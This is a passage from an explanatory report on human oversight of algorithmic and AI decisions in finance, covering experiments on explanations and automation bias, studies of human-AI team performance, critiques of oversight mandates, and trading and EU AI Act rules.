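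The effort that checking takes could explain these results. A highlighted route makes an error visible to anyone who follows it. A fluent paragraph about why a review is positive gives readers more to consider but doesn't make a mistake much easier to see. The rationale in the Korean pension experiment also didn't make the recommended portfolio any easier to check, and it had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice.

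#### The FCA's credit experiment

The best test in a financial setting comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 British adults judged whether an algorithm had made the right decision on five invented credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, knew the algorithm could make errors, and earned money for each correct judgement.

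Two decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful rejections. In one, the algorithm used false data showing a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it rejected someone with an income of £180,000 only because of the number of debt-collection accounts. In the third, it ignored important facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants. Another showed which factors the algorithm had used and how important they were. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the percentage of people who judged each case correctly, leaving out the factors-only version.

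| Case | List of available data | Combined explanation | Combined explanation with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Important facts ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The combined explanation helped slightly with the false data, because people could compare it with the applicant's profile. But the explanation also made faults in the algorithm's reasoning harder to catch, and adding the rule made them harder still. With the rule, fewer than a third of people challenged the decision that had ignored important facts.

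Belton and colleagues suggest that when people saw how the algorithm worked, they checked whether it had followed its logic and stopped asking whether the logic was sound. The effect of the rule supports this, because the last two groups' explanations differed only in the rule. Another possible reason the simple list did better is that it included facts the algorithm had ignored and put them beside the average for past applicants, which may have made a very high income stand out.

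People who saw any of the fuller explanations were also more likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72% of people who saw the list), even though they made worse judgements overall. A firm that tested its explanations only by asking customers how they felt would have chosen one of the less effective versions.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the list was better than no explanation. The "right" answer in the last two cases depended on the researchers' own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment, and a cautious lender might disagree with it. Three of the four rejections were wrong, which favoured people who tended to challenge rejections, but that tendency can't explain the differences between groups because all the groups did about equally well on the correct rejection.

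Automated trading services could easily create the same problem. An investor might read that her program sells any share that falls 10% below its recent average, check that a share did fall that far, and feel satisfied. She has confirmed that the program followed its rule without considering whether the rule is a good one. For commentary, the most useful explanation would include facts that could prove it wrong. If an app attributes a fall to a sales forecast published at 2:00 p.m., it should also show that the price began falling at 1:40 p.m. and that competitors' shares fell just as far.

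### Flagging a case or recommending an action

Software can also point out that a decision is important and leave the answer to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments without suggesting a move. They also played some games without help.

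Recommendations and flags were both better than no help. Recommendations improved the immediate move more than flags did, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, even though the recommendations were almost always right. The likely reason is that players who accept a move without working it out don't fully understand the position it creates. Flags made players think harder, and their later moves improved too.

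Traders could face a similar problem. If software recommends a hedge and the trader accepts it without thinking, she may struggle to adjust it an hour later when the market has changed. If the software instead flagged that her position had become unusually risky, she would have to work out why. But using a flag takes time and skill. Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommendations, but gave weaker players less. Poulidis and colleagues therefore suggest giving people reliable recommendations when they are in a hurry or mentally exhausted.

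The chess experiment can't show how flags affect overreliance on wrong advice, because the AI hardly ever gave wrong advice. Flags do remove one source of overreliance, since they don't show an answer that people could copy. But they can also lead to omission errors, because someone who gets used to flags may check less carefully when none appears. People will also ignore flags, as they do other alerts, if most are false alarms.

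### Whether adding a person helps

All these remedies assume that a person improves on what the software would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results.

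Both studies measure differences in units of standard deviation so they can combine experiments with different scoring systems. A result of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone, if scores follow a bell curve.

| | 2024 study | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
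| Number of results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. This pattern is much more credible because the update also found it in almost entirely different experiments. The combination's shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 when the researchers exclude unusual experiments, but remains statistically significant.

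The loss may occur partly because people struggle to decide when to overrule the software. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well are probably better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

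In the 2024 study, combining people and AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better. The update supports only part of this. People still gained much more from AI when it was stronger than they were, but when people were stronger, the combination no longer beat them by a wide margin. An expert trader using an average AI therefore may not do better than the trader alone.

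The two studies also differ on explanations. In the 2024 study, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This does not necessarily mean that explanations help people catch errors. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and its explanations raise people's acceptance of its right answers from 70% to 85% and of its wrong answers from 50% to 65%. People's accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%, even though they would accept more of the AI's errors.

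Dividing the work looks more promising. In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. On a trading desk, software could check every order against its limits, which people do badly, while the trader decided whether the client's request made sense. The evidence is only suggestive, because the update tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

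The update's figures also warrant some caution. The AI agents could have missed some studies or misread the designs of others, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Even if the averages are right, they don't show that firms should remove people from trading. They compare a person and a system working together with whichever did better alone, and a firm may not know in advance which that will be. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to very rare and expensive errors. But a firm that employs a monitor to catch those errors should test whether she can.

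### Green's objection to oversight rules

Legislators often respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do what such policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies can therefore make matters worse, because officials who believe that a person will catch the errors may adopt a flawed algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

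Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides catching errors, a person in the loop can take responsibility, treat someone affected by a decision with dignity, or slow a process down. They criticise laws that require a person without making that person's purpose clear. This answers part of Green's objection, because a complaints handler at a broker can be valuable even if she rarely spots a software fault, but it doesn't help a firm that relies on her to spot them.

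Another reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which firms can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists what an overseer needs: the power to affect the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Knight Capital's staff could disconnect the system, but their main screen displayed neither the firm's limits nor accurate figures. Better conditions might well have reduced the loss, so the failure doesn't prove that people can't oversee trading software.

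Green's argument concerns governments. A firm that trades with its own money differs in that it pays for its software's mistakes, so it has a strong reason to find out whether the people monitoring it are any use. The argument applies better when customers bear the loss. The German bankers who made AI advice more persuasive but no better on average provided something close to the false reassurance that Green describes. His demand for evidence is also compatible with both replies, since a firm could keep its human approver and publish how many planted errors she catches.

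### What the law requires

The main trading rules require firms to have controls but let them decide most of the details. The AI Act deals directly with people's tendency to rely on AI, but covers few of the uses in this field.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with direct access to exchanges, or that give customers access | Controls that stop orders above credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong or duplicated | Since 2011 |
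| EU algorithmic trading standards (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) | Investment firms that use algorithms to trade | Order limits, real-time monitoring and a way to cancel all open orders at once | Since January 2018 |
| UK rule MAR 7A.3.2 | UK firms that use algorithms to trade | Effective systems and controls, including suitable limits, that prevent erroneous orders | Since January 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |

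Rule 15c3-5 applies whether a person or a program creates an order. It requires brokers to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify those controls every year, but it does not require a person to approve each order. The SEC's action against Knight Capital was its first under this rule.

The EU's standards set more detailed requirements for monitoring. Firms must monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, and their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This in effect requires a second approver where one is most useful. But a fast alert helps only if staff respond to it, and Citigroup's covering desk did not. The FCA found that the bank had breached MAR 7A.3.2.

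The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly, choose to disregard it, and stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and allows exceptions.

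Awareness of a bias is a weak safeguard, judging by the flight crews who still missed events after training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In practice, a supplier can add a warning to its software but can't control how many alerts a bank's staff have to handle in an hour.

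These duties are not yet in force for financial uses. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed in July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include consumer credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

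Trading and market commentary are not on the list. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include AI that scores people for a loan or mortgage, but exclude AI used only to decide whether an investor may borrow against her shares. They also exclude AI that classifies customers to assess whether a product suits them, as long as it plays no part in judging creditworthiness. The law firm William Fry reads the rules as normally excluding tools mainly meant to detect fraud or money laundering. Much of the software that produces financial alerts therefore falls outside Article 14.

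Under a broader training duty in the Act, companies that supply or use AI of any kind have had to ensure since February 2025 that their staff understand it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakens this to a duty to take measures that support staff's understanding. The duty covers a broker's employees who use AI to write market summaries, but not the customers who read them. An older rule still protects those customers by requiring an investment firm's communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, whether a person or a program wrote them.
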